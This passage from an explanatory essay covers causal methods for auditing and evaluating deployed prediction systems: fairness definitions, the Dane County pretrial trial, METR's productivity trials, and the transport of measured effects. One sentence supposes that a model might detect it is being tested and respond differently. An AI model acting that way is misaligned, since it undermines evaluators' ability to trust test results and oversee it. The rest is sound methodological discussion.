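In this example, counterfactual fairness permits only a lottery. Suppose the highest chance of admission for any combination of race and score is 90%. An applicant with that combination must also have an average chance of 90% if their race had been different. They might then have had any score, so the average is over all the scores in the other group. None of those chances exceeds 90%, so all of them must equal 90%. The same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must also have a 90% chance. Everyone therefore has the same chance, whatever their score, and because places are limited, that chance can be at most b.

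In a hypothetical example of this drawback, a college has 200 places and 500 applicants from each of two groups. High scorers have an 80% chance of graduating if admitted, and low scorers have a 40% chance. The target group has 100 high scorers, and the other group has 300.

| Policy | Students from the target group | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery with a 20% chance for everyone | 100 | 112 |
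| Admit 100 high scorers and 10 low scorers from the target group, and 90 high scorers from the other group | 110 | 156 |

The lottery is worse on both goals, so nobody who cares only about these goals would choose it, whatever their λ. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, a counterfactually fair policy could use age to admit people but still could not use their scores.

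The argument for a lottery fails if a change of race would shift every score by the same amount, as in the coaching model with ρ = 1. Cutoffs that differ by that amount are then counterfactually fair. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such exact shifts to be rare. Kusner and colleagues avoid the lottery by treating background variables as if they were known, but a college that knows only race and scores usually can't recover those variables exactly.

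Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a broader theorem that also covers other definitions. One is counterfactual equalised odds, which requires groups to have equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not. The proof starts from policies that no alternative beats on both goals. Such a policy must admit the most promising applicants in each group first. Otherwise the college could replace a weaker applicant with a stronger one from the same group and gain graduates without losing diversity. The policy therefore has one cutoff per group.

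Once the college sets one group's cutoff, the requirement of equal admission rates among applicants who would graduate determines the other group's cutoff, and the number of places determines the first. At most one policy meets both constraints, and it must also produce equal rates among applicants who would not graduate. Those rates could match only by coincidence, and a slight change in those applicants' scores would make them unequal. So for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies the definition is worse on both goals than some available alternative.

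The theorem assumes that decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which ones are worth admitting at all. It does not cover every causal definition. For example, a college can sometimes equalise the rates at which rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted without such a loss, although not in some common cases. The problem also affects an ordinary version of equalised odds, which is not a causal definition.

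The theorem compares policies only by their results. Someone who thinks race should never affect admission might accept a policy that produces fewer graduates, though perhaps not a lottery that ignores preparation. The better policy may also be unavailable in practice, because it can require different cutoffs for different groups.

Silva separates predictions from decisions. A college could use a counterfactually fair prediction of grades and still consider diversity when it allocates places. But a fair prediction can leave out a real risk. If customers avoid a business because of its owner's ethnicity, the owner is more likely to default on a loan, and the default may hurt the owner as well as the bank. Silva suggests that governments or charities could share the cost of such failures.

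### Can race or sex be a cause?

Counterfactual fairness requires some idea of what it means for the same person to belong to another group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an analyst must first choose which counterfactual worlds to compare. An applicant whose sex had been different from birth might have gone to another school, while one whose sex differed only on the application form would have gone to the same school.

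Some statisticians argue that race and sex cannot be causes because no experimenter can assign them. Kusner and colleagues reply that changing someone's race is shorthand for a combination of more specific changes, each of which may be possible on its own even if nobody could make them all together.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a different objection, which is that calling something discrimination evaluates it as well as describing it. Detecting discrimination therefore requires an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices, and a measured effect of race cannot replace either.

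Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this objection to causal graphs. They distinguish the effects of a category from the features that make it up. Being Catholic does not cause belief in the resurrection of Christ in the way that a rock breaks a window, because the belief is part of Catholicism. Causal graphs assume modularity, meaning that an intervention can change one mechanism without changing the others. A graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" would imply that all Catholics could switch to Saturday services at a temple without changing what Catholicism is.

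Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is similar. In the Berkeley admissions case, a graph may show choice of department as an effect of sex. But the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in society, so removing that association would change the category itself. Likewise, in the coaching example, if poorer access to coaching is part of what it means to belong to group 0, then the 10 points are not an effect of membership, and it is unclear what the same applicant in group 1 would be like.

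One reply, which James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011, is to study the effect of perceived race. An experimenter can change what a decision-maker perceives, for example by changing the applicant's name. This approach suits AI systems that read only text, because the evaluator controls everything they receive. But it would leave out the coaching gap, which arose before anyone saw the application. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) also notes the criticism that perception does not capture the many dimensions of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) examine the common practice of equating the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. This practice matters because studies of that effect could establish or discredit claims in court.

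Maya Sen and Omar Wasow instead describe race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of elements that researchers can study separately. As Mossé and colleagues summarise this view, racial discrimination occurs if any element causes worse treatment. Separating the elements makes experiments possible, but this definition may count too much as discrimination. If neighbourhood is one of the elements, an employer who prefers people with short commutes would be discriminating by race.

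According to *Which Effect of Race?* (2026), Sen and Wasow's approach also assumes that race is socially constructed. The disagreement is therefore about what follows from that assumption, including whether an effect of race has to hold everything else equal.

Mossé and colleagues propose a way to treat race as both a cause and a social construct, using an analogy with colour. If a bird pecks at anything red, it pecks at a crimson object both because the object is crimson and because it is red. These are not separate causes, because "red" and "crimson" describe the same colour at two levels of detail. Similarly, race can be a high-level description of features such as ancestry, appearance, name and education. Changing someone's race in the model means changing some of these features, so nobody has to change race while holding all of them fixed.

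This works only if the different ways of making the high-level change have about the same effect. A name swap, for example, measures the effect of race if changing the name has about the same effect as changing the other features that make up race. An auditor can partly check this by varying names, colleges and addresses separately. If the score changes with the name but not with the other signals, "an effect of names" is more accurate than "an effect of race". Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that someone must still decide which features belong to race, and that this is partly a moral judgement. Their model makes the choice explicit so that others can challenge it.

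Researchers can also study the circumstances that disadvantage people, rather than their group membership. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) argues that race and sex are not plausible causes of many features of a person's environment, and that those features can harm people of any group. For the test, a researcher could run an experiment to measure the effect of coaching everyone, and the employer or a government could act on the result. But the result would not show whether the employer had treated a particular applicant unfairly.

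### What an auditor can still claim

Even if all these objections hold, an auditor can report how changing an applicant's name affects their score. This requires access to the system but not a causal model of society.

Barach's audit of individual hiring decisions has the same advantage. Each decision it flags comes with a pair of inputs that the system actually treated differently.

Stronger claims need more support.

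| Claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Changing the name lowered this applicant's score | Access to the system |
| The system responds to signs of race | Similar results from several signs of race, and controls for other things they suggest, such as social class |
| The system treated this applicant worse because of race | A defensible account of which features make up race, and evidence that they affected the score |
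| The employer would have accepted this applicant had they belonged to another group | A causal model of how group membership shaped the whole application, including assumptions that no data can test |

*Causal Humility* (2026) treats uncertainty about causal models as a governance problem, because causal explanations can influence which differences people consider legitimate and where they intervene. An auditor who says how a person would have fared in another group should therefore state the model and show how the answer changes under plausible alternatives. For the applicant who scored 65, the auditor could report a 39% to 100% chance of passing in group 1 and explain why they ruled out correlations below 0.5.

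## Does an accurate system improve the outcomes it is used for?

An AI system can be accurate and fair without improving the outcomes it is used for. A hospital that buys a system to predict deaths hopes to prevent some of them. Preventing them depends on what doctors do with the predictions and whether those actions help, but accuracy scores measure only the predictions.

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk below that of pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that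 followed the model would have sent asthmatic patients home, where they would not have received that care.

The model had learned the risk under the hospitals' existing treatment decisions. For patients with features x, this is

P(death | x) = Σ_a P(death | x, a) × P(a | x)

where a is the place of treatment and P(a | x) is how often doctors chose it. To decide whether to admit a patient, a hospital needs a different quantity:

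P(death | do(home), x) − P(death | do(hospital), x)

Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients would die if admitted to hospital and 25% if sent home, while for other patients the figures are 10% and 12%. If doctors admit everyone, an accurate model predicts a risk of 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the rest. It ranks asthmatic patients as being at lower risk, although admission reduces their risk by 20 percentage points and the others' by only 2.

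The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, because they could see the weight it gave to asthma and correct it. They could have corrected the network for asthma too, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns they didn't know about, such as a lower risk for pregnant women, who might also have received unusually aggressive treatment.

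Caruana and colleagues later built an accurate model that people can read. They trained it on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model also predicted lower risk for people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly because these patients too had received earlier or more intensive care. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal a problem, since those patients received the same care. In a talk, Caruana (2022) noted that the original model would suit a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. An insurer only needs to know what will happen under the usual care.

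### When a harmful system looks accurate

If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home, more of them would have died and the model's predictions would have become visibly wrong. Other harmful models keep predicting well, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). In their example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. The centre therefore treats patients with slow-growing tumours, although fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

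The table adds invented numbers for 100 patients with each kind of tumour. In this example, radiotherapy raises survival from 30% to 50% for fast-growing tumours and makes no difference for slow-growing ones.

| | Slow-growing: survivors | Fast-growing: survivors | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 | 0.60 |
| After: only slow-growing tumours get it | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 | 0.70 |

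The model causes 20 more deaths, yet its AUC rises because withholding treatment widens the gap between the two groups. A team that monitored only the AUC would conclude the launch had gone well.

A model can also improve outcomes while its measured accuracy falls. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. A model identifies the high-risk patients, doctors give them a drug, and only 12 of them have heart attacks. The total falls from 40 to 22, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53 because the two groups now have almost the same risk. The team might withdraw the model because of its lower AUC, even though using it prevented 18 heart attacks.

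Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, and the mix of patients stays the same.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
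| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely meet these conditions, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a test.

Monitoring calibration helps somewhat. A model is calibrated if, for example, about half of the patients to whom it gives a 50% chance of survival survive. In the radiotherapy example, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours drops from the predicted 50% to 30%, which should prompt an investigation. But useful models lose calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model in their setting is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed anyone's expected outcome. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect.

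A common response to lost calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. Here the retrained model would correctly predict 30% survival for fast-growing tumours, and the centre would keep denying radiotherapy to the patients who benefit from it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that guidance from US and European medical regulators mostly recommends monitoring predictive performance, which would not protect patients in this case.

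### Outcomes that nobody observes

Even measuring accuracy is difficult when a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. A court learns whether someone would commit a crime on release only if it releases them, and an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. A doctor who treats a patient never learns how that patient would have done without treatment. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

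Suppose a risk score labels 100 arrested people as high risk. Half have family support, and 20% of them would miss court if released, compared with 60% of the other half, so the rate for the whole group would be 40%. A judge who can see who has support releases only those people, and the records show a rate of 20%. If people with low scores miss court 15% of the time, the records show a gap of 5 percentage points between the high and low scores, when the real gap is 25. Adjusting for the judge's choices would require data on family support, and the records would still contain no outcomes for high-risk people without support, because the judge released none of them.

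Randomly choosing which cases come with a score avoids part of this problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an experiment can identify the score's effect on a judge's errors, even though nobody can count all the errors. Court records reveal when a judge releases someone who then misbehaves, but not when a judge requires bail from someone who would have behaved well without it.

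Let D = 1 if the judge requires cash bail, and let Y(0) = 1 if the person would misbehave when released without it. Random assignment means that the share of people who would behave well, P(Y(0) = 0), is the same on average with and without the score. Each of these people either goes free or gets unnecessary bail, so

change in unnecessary bail = −(change in correct releases)

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 600 behave well and 150 do not. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 580 behave well and 140 do not. The score prevented 10 bad releases, but 20 fewer well-behaved people went free, so 20 more must have received unnecessary bail. Total errors therefore rise by 10, even though we don't know how many unnecessary bail decisions each group had.

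### The pretrial trial in Dane County

Ben-Michael and colleagues developed this method for a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses a person's age, current charge and criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these with local policy to recommend conditions of release. The formulas are much simpler than a modern AI model, but the trial's design would suit any system that advises a person who makes the final decision.

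In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether an arrested person must deposit cash bail or can leave without paying. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner received a printout of the scores and recommendation only in even-numbered cases. Case numbers are not literally random, but no official could think of a way to manipulate them. The software blocked printing in odd-numbered cases, and everyone at the hearing could see the case number and notice a mistake. The trial thus randomised whether the commissioner received the printout, while the commissioner stayed free to set bail in every case.

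Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the interim data. The commissioner's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. When the decision and the recommendation differed, the recommendation was usually harsher. The printout did not significantly change the overall error rate or the rate of either kind of error.

The analysis assumes that the printout affected people's later behaviour only through the choice between cash bail and release without payment. There are two reasons to doubt this. Greiner and colleagues observed that the commissioner usually mentioned the scores aloud when announcing a decision, so arrested people could hear them. The printout also recommended a level of supervision, which Ben-Michael and colleagues left out of their analysis.

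Comparing outcomes directly does not require this assumption. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Among people who scored 5 for risk of a new crime, 45% could leave without paying when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when it was unavailable. Most of this difference came from more people being given bail of $500 or less. But 28% of people in cases with the printout had a new arrest or charge, compared with 27% in cases without it. The trial also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

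The trial makes a large improvement very unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, so Danser and colleagues' conclusion that the system "simply had no effect" is slightly too strong. The first 12 of the trial's 30 months produced 2,262 cases, so each group probably had 2,500 to 3,000 over the full trial. At that size, the difference in new crime between the groups has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

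Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. First, the scores may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well, since people with high scores missed court only slightly more often. That evidence comes from people who spent at least a day out of jail, so selective labels could have made the scores look weaker than they were. Second, bail may rarely change behaviour. They estimate that it would deter only about 5% of arrested people from misbehaving. If so, even a much better predictor could do little good through bail decisions. Requiring bail from an extra 13% of people, as happened among those who scored 5, would prevent misbehaviour in only about 0.65% of cases.

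The commissioner who heard most of the cases believed that the printout improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on outcomes. Surveying users would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion. The limited effect was not unusual. A review by Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, finds that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

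### METR's trials of AI coding tools

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials of whether AI tools make programmers faster. The first ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026).

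That result is now out of date because the tools have improved. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks with AI took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

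Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 1 hour on six of them and 8 hours on each of the other four, which cuts the total from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer submits only the first six tasks, even a perfectly randomised trial will show a saving of just 10%. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks, but far below the saving across all ten.

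Dropping tasks after random assignment is a different problem, because it makes the two groups differ. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the hardest ones, the remaining tasks without AI would be easier on average, and AI would look less helpful than it was. It was also difficult to measure how long tasks took, because developers who ran AI agents often worked on something else while they waited.

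A reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speed-up at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. These appear to be the latest published estimates from METR's trials, and they describe tools that are about a year old. More recent figures come from surveys. *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* (VibecodedThis) reproduces a METR chart in which technical workers estimated in early 2026 that AI made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times more valuable. These estimates are of value rather than time, and the first trial showed that developers can badly misjudge their own productivity. Both the surveys and METR's interviews suggest that AI now speeds developers up, but they don't establish by how much.

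### Designing a trial of a deployed system

The choice of what to randomise affects most of the problems above. Randomising individual cases, as in Dane County, gives the most precise results for a given number of cases. But a person who handles cases both with and without a printout can carry information from one to the other. The commissioner said that as he became familiar with the scores, he got better at guessing them in cases without a printout. If he guessed correctly and acted on the guess in 30% of those cases, a true effect of 20 points on his decisions would be measured as 14.

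Someone arrested twice could also appear in both groups, and the commissioner might remember the earlier printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues reduced this risk by studying only first arrests. In three trials elsewhere, the Dane County researchers assigned people instead of cases, so that each person stayed in one group. That prevents spillover between one person's cases, but it doesn't stop a judge from learning how the scores work.

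Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising caregivers rather than patients, so that some caregivers have access to a prediction model and others do not. This prevents a doctor from applying what they learned from the model to patients in the comparison group, although doctors with access may still talk to those without it. Randomising whole hospitals reduces that risk further.

The disadvantage is a loss of precision, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per doctor and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of

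1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 40 doctors each treat 50 patients and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 3.45. The 2,000 patients then provide about as much information as 580 individually randomised patients.

METR faces a similar choice. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would remove the incentive to hold back particular tasks. But even fewer enthusiasts would agree to take part if they might have to work entirely without AI, and the estimate would be less precise. METR is also considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments that assign developers fixed tasks. This prevents them from choosing their tasks, but the assigned tasks may not resemble their usual work.

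Researchers should count every case in the group to which they assigned it, even if someone ignores the assignment. They should also report how many cases are missing from each group. If 10% of the cases without AI have no recorded outcome, researchers can calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about those outcomes.

The system and its surroundings may change while a trial is running. During the Dane County trial, the county stopped requiring drug tests for everyone on release and introduced text reminders of court dates. These changes affected both groups, so they did not bias the comparison. But the reminders may have left less room for the scores to reduce missed court dates. The provider of an AI product may also replace the model partway through a trial. Evaluators should record the version that handled each case, run both groups at the same time, and compare cases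 from the same period. Otherwise they may mistake a change over time for an effect of the system.

An average can also hide harm to a subgroup. An early analysis of the Dane County data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that the printout had little overall effect on decisions. It also found evidence, though only suggestive, that the printout made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. Women made up 21% of the cases that Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed, so the margin of error for women alone is more than twice as wide as for everyone. A trial that has to detect harm to a particular group needs enough people from that group, and its plan should name the group in advance, because searching through dozens of subgroups afterwards will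 usually turn up a few differences by chance.

### When a trial is unethical or too slow

Sending asthmatic pneumonia patients home at random would be wrong, because doctors have good reason to believe that some would die. Caruana and colleagues note that randomising care to obtain better training data is usually unethical. Randomising whether a doctor sees a prediction is easier to justify if nobody yet knows whether seeing it helps and the doctor can still choose any treatment. Before such a trial, a hospital can run the model and record its advice without showing it to the treating doctors. This reveals how often the model would disagree with them and lets specialists look for dangerous advice, but it cannot show whether following the advice would help.

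An existing trial can also provide evidence about systems that were not part of it. Suppose a new algorithm and a judge disagree in 300 of 1,000 past cases. In 200 of these, the judge released someone for whom the algorithm would have required bail, and 40 of those people misbehaved. The algorithm would have been wrong about the other 160, which is 120 more errors than the judge made. In the other 100 cases, the judge required bail and the algorithm would not have. Nobody knows how those people would have behaved without bail, so the algorithm could have made anywhere from 100 fewer errors to 100 more. Overall, it would have made between 20 and 220 more errors than the judge.

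Ben-Michael and colleagues used bounds of this kind to ask what would have happened if the Dane County recommendations had replaced the commissioner. The recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary bail. So would decisions by Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, given the same information. Researchers can use this method to reject a bad system without letting it decide any real cases, but the bounds are too wide to be useful unless the system and the people mostly agree.

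Trials can also take too long. The final Dane County results appeared in January 2024, more than six years after the trial began. The county did not wait for them and planned to provide the scores in all eligible cases from January 3, 2020 (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

Measuring something that responds sooner saves time but can mislead. In Dane County, the printout changed decisions immediately but had no detectable effect on crime or missed court dates, so an evaluator who measured only decisions might have reported a success. If an organisation plans to introduce a system gradually, a better option is to randomise the order in which its sites receive it. Sites that don't yet have the system then serve as a comparison group, and the launch takes no longer than it otherwise would.

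Without a randomised experiment, evaluators can sometimes estimate effects from the way an institution already makes decisions. If a hospital gives extra care to patients with a risk score above 70, patients who score 69 and 71 are probably similar, so comparing their outcomes estimates the effect of the extra care for patients near the cutoff. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, comparing strict and lenient judges can help to estimate what would have happened if people detained by the strict judges had been released. If neither method is available, the evaluator may have to adjust for confounders using logged data and defend the assumption that the log records every important one.

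Simple comparisons of outcomes before and after a launch are usually weaker, because organisations often change several things at once. Greiner and colleagues warned that Dane County's other reforms would make such a comparison hard to interpret. Mecklenburg County in North Carolina adopted the same scores in 2014. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the scores, cites a study of more than 60,000 people there that found less use of money bail and no increase in missed court dates or new crime. But that study measured the combined effect of the scores and related policy changes, so the policy changes alone might have produced the same results.

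## Will a measured effect hold in deployment or after a model update?

A randomised trial measures an effect on the cases it included, with the people and software as they were at the time. The Dane County trial, for example, measured how one printout affected bail decisions in one county. An assurance team usually needs to know about other cases, and even a perfect experiment can mislead about those. Deployment may bring a different mix of cases. Cases that look the same may respond differently, perhaps because the model detected that it was being tested. The system itself may also have changed. These differences often occur together because, as Frauen and colleagues note, models, users and tasks adapt to one another over time.

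Transport means using stated assumptions to apply an effect measured in one setting to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A warning that results may not generalise identifies a threat, but a reader who wants to use the results also needs to know what would have to be true for them to generalise.

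### The transport formula

Pearl and Bareinboim start with a treatment that researchers have tested in Los Angeles, with a separate estimate for each age group. New York's population is older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the result for New York is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

where z is the age group and the star marks New York. The trial supplies the first factor and New York's population records supply the second, so nobody has to run an experiment in New York. The arithmetic is the same as in the adjustment formula for the router, but the weights come from a different population.

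Now take an invented safeguard that checks an AI agent's commands before they run.

| | Failures without the safeguard | Failures with it | Effect | Share of test tasks | Share of deployment tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 80% | 30% |
| Long tasks | 40% | 35% | 5 points | 20% | 70% |

Effect in testing: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points

Effect in deployment: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 5 = 9.5 points

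A team that quoted the test result would promise nearly twice the real benefit.

The formula assumes that the failure rates with and without the safeguard are the same in deployment as in the test. If short tasks in deployment failed only 15% of the time without the safeguard, it could not cut their failures by 20 points. A team that deployed the agent before adding the safeguard can check the rates without it, which should have been near 30% on short tasks and 40% on long ones. A mismatch would show that the deployment tasks differ from the test tasks. The safeguard could still work less well than it did in the test even if the rates match, though a match would be encouraging.

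### When long tasks differ in kind

Task length may only be a proxy for what determines the effect. Suppose the safeguard cuts failures by 10 points on long tasks that use local files but does nothing on long tasks in outside systems, where it can't determine what a command will do. The long test tasks were split evenly between the two kinds, so the average effect on them was 5 points. If 90% of long tasks in deployment involve outside systems, the effect on long tasks falls to 1 point, and the overall effect is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 6.7 points instead of 9.5.

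A team that recorded where each task took place can split the long tasks into these two kinds and get the right answer from the same formula. If the test had included no tasks in outside systems, no weighting would help, because the team would have no data on how the safeguard performs there.

Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this point with language skill as a stand-in for age. A New Yorker may be much older than someone in Los Angeles with the same skill, and so may respond differently to the treatment. They also show that reweighting can introduce an error. If New Yorkers learn the language younger but the two cities have the same age distribution, the Los Angeles result applies to New York without reweighting.

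The same could happen with the safeguard. A new logging tool that counts more steps per task could raise the recorded share of long tasks from 20% to 70% even though the tasks hadn't changed. The safeguard's effect would still be 17 points, and the reweighted figure of 9.5 would be wrong. No one can tell from the shares alone whether the tasks or the logging changed, so someone has to investigate the cause.

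The simple formula no longer applies if the safeguard makes tasks longer, for instance because the agent tries again after each blocked command. Task length is then partly a result of the treatment. The team could instead sort tasks by something fixed when the task arrives, such as the type of request.

Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible by adding markers to a causal graph that point at each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two settings. In the simple version of the safeguard example, a marker points at task length but none points at failure, which encodes the assumption that tasks of equal length respond alike in both settings. For more complicated graphs, *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a complete procedure that decides whether an effect can be transported and, if it can, returns the formula. The procedure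 takes the markers as given, so it can't detect that a team has left one out.

### Tracing a fall in performance to its sources

A team often first learns that deployment differs from testing when performance drops. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use a causal graph to divide the drop among the things that changed. The graph splits the data into mechanisms, each describing how one variable depends on its direct causes. To estimate how well the model would have performed if only some of the mechanisms had changed, the method gives more weight to the original cases that resemble the new ones.

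Suppose the agent with the safeguard fails on 15% of test tasks, as the table above implies, and on 34.5% of tasks in deployment. A larger share of the deployment tasks are long, and the agent now fails on 45% of long tasks instead of 35%.

| What has changed | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
| Only the mix of tasks | 27.5% |
| Only the failure rate on long tasks | 17% |
| Both | 34.5% |

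The change in mix accounts for 12.5 of the 19.5 additional points if it comes first, and 17.5 if it comes second, because long tasks have already become harder by then. Zhang and colleagues average over all possible orders, using a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. Here it assigns 15 points to the mix and 4.5 to the harder long tasks. Averaging is a convention for dividing the points that neither change would have caused alone.

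The method assumes that the graph is right and includes every relevant variable, that the mechanisms can change independently, and that the original data contain some cases like each of the new ones. The direction of the arrows also affects the result. Flu causes fever, so if a flu outbreak makes a diagnostic model less accurate, the analyst should attribute the whole drop to the higher rate of flu. A graph with the arrow from fever to flu would fit the same data, but an analyst using it would attribute the drop partly to more fever and partly to a changed link between fever and flu.

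Zhang and colleagues first checked the method on artificial and partly artificial data where they knew what had changed. They then trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the US Midwest and tested it at four in the South. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 29.5% of this increase to a difference in patients' ages. When the researchers added older patients to the training data, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

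This result is encouraging, but it was not a hard test. The researchers had created much of the age difference by removing older patients from the Midwestern data, so the remedy reversed their own change. They did not try to fix the other 70% of the drop. The two percentages also measure different things, since the attribution describes the original model and the remedy produced a new one.

They also studied models that detect tumours in tissue images from five hospitals. The method attributed most of the accuracy loss at new hospitals to differences in the images rather than to a change in how images relate to diagnoses. This fits earlier findings that adapting models to unlabelled images from a new hospital helps.

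Later work relaxes some of the requirements or extends the method:

- *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests whether any sizeable subgroup has suffered a large drop, then looks for the variables that explain it. It doesn't need a detailed causal graph.
- *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the Shapley approach to models that outline structures in medical images.
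- *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers faults in the software that prepares a model's data together with changes in the population. Engineers can often trace a fault to a particular table or program, but this doesn't tell them how much it harmed the model.

### Do models built on causes generalise better?

If some mechanisms stay the same across settings, a developer might try to build a model that relies only on those. Suppose a model predicts Y from Y's direct causes, and settings differ in how common those causes are but not in how they produce Y. Then P(Y | causes) is the same in every setting, and the model stays valid. A model that also uses symptoms of Y, or features that merely accompany it, may fail when their relation to Y changes.

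*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which shape determines an object's label and colour is only correlated with it. Colour matched the label 98% of the time in training, but the researchers reversed this relation in the test. An ordinary model's accuracy fell to 14%, while that of a model that used only shape stayed near 85%. The simulation demonstrates the logic of the argument, but it can't show how often real data behave like this because the researchers chose the reversal.

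The mathematical guarantee is also limited to the worst case. If the features include all of Y's causes and the mechanism producing Y never changes, the causal model has the smallest worst-case error over arbitrarily large changes in the features. A model with more features can easily be more accurate in a setting that has changed only a little.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that ordinary training, when done carefully, matched or beat methods designed to generalize to new domains across seven datasets.

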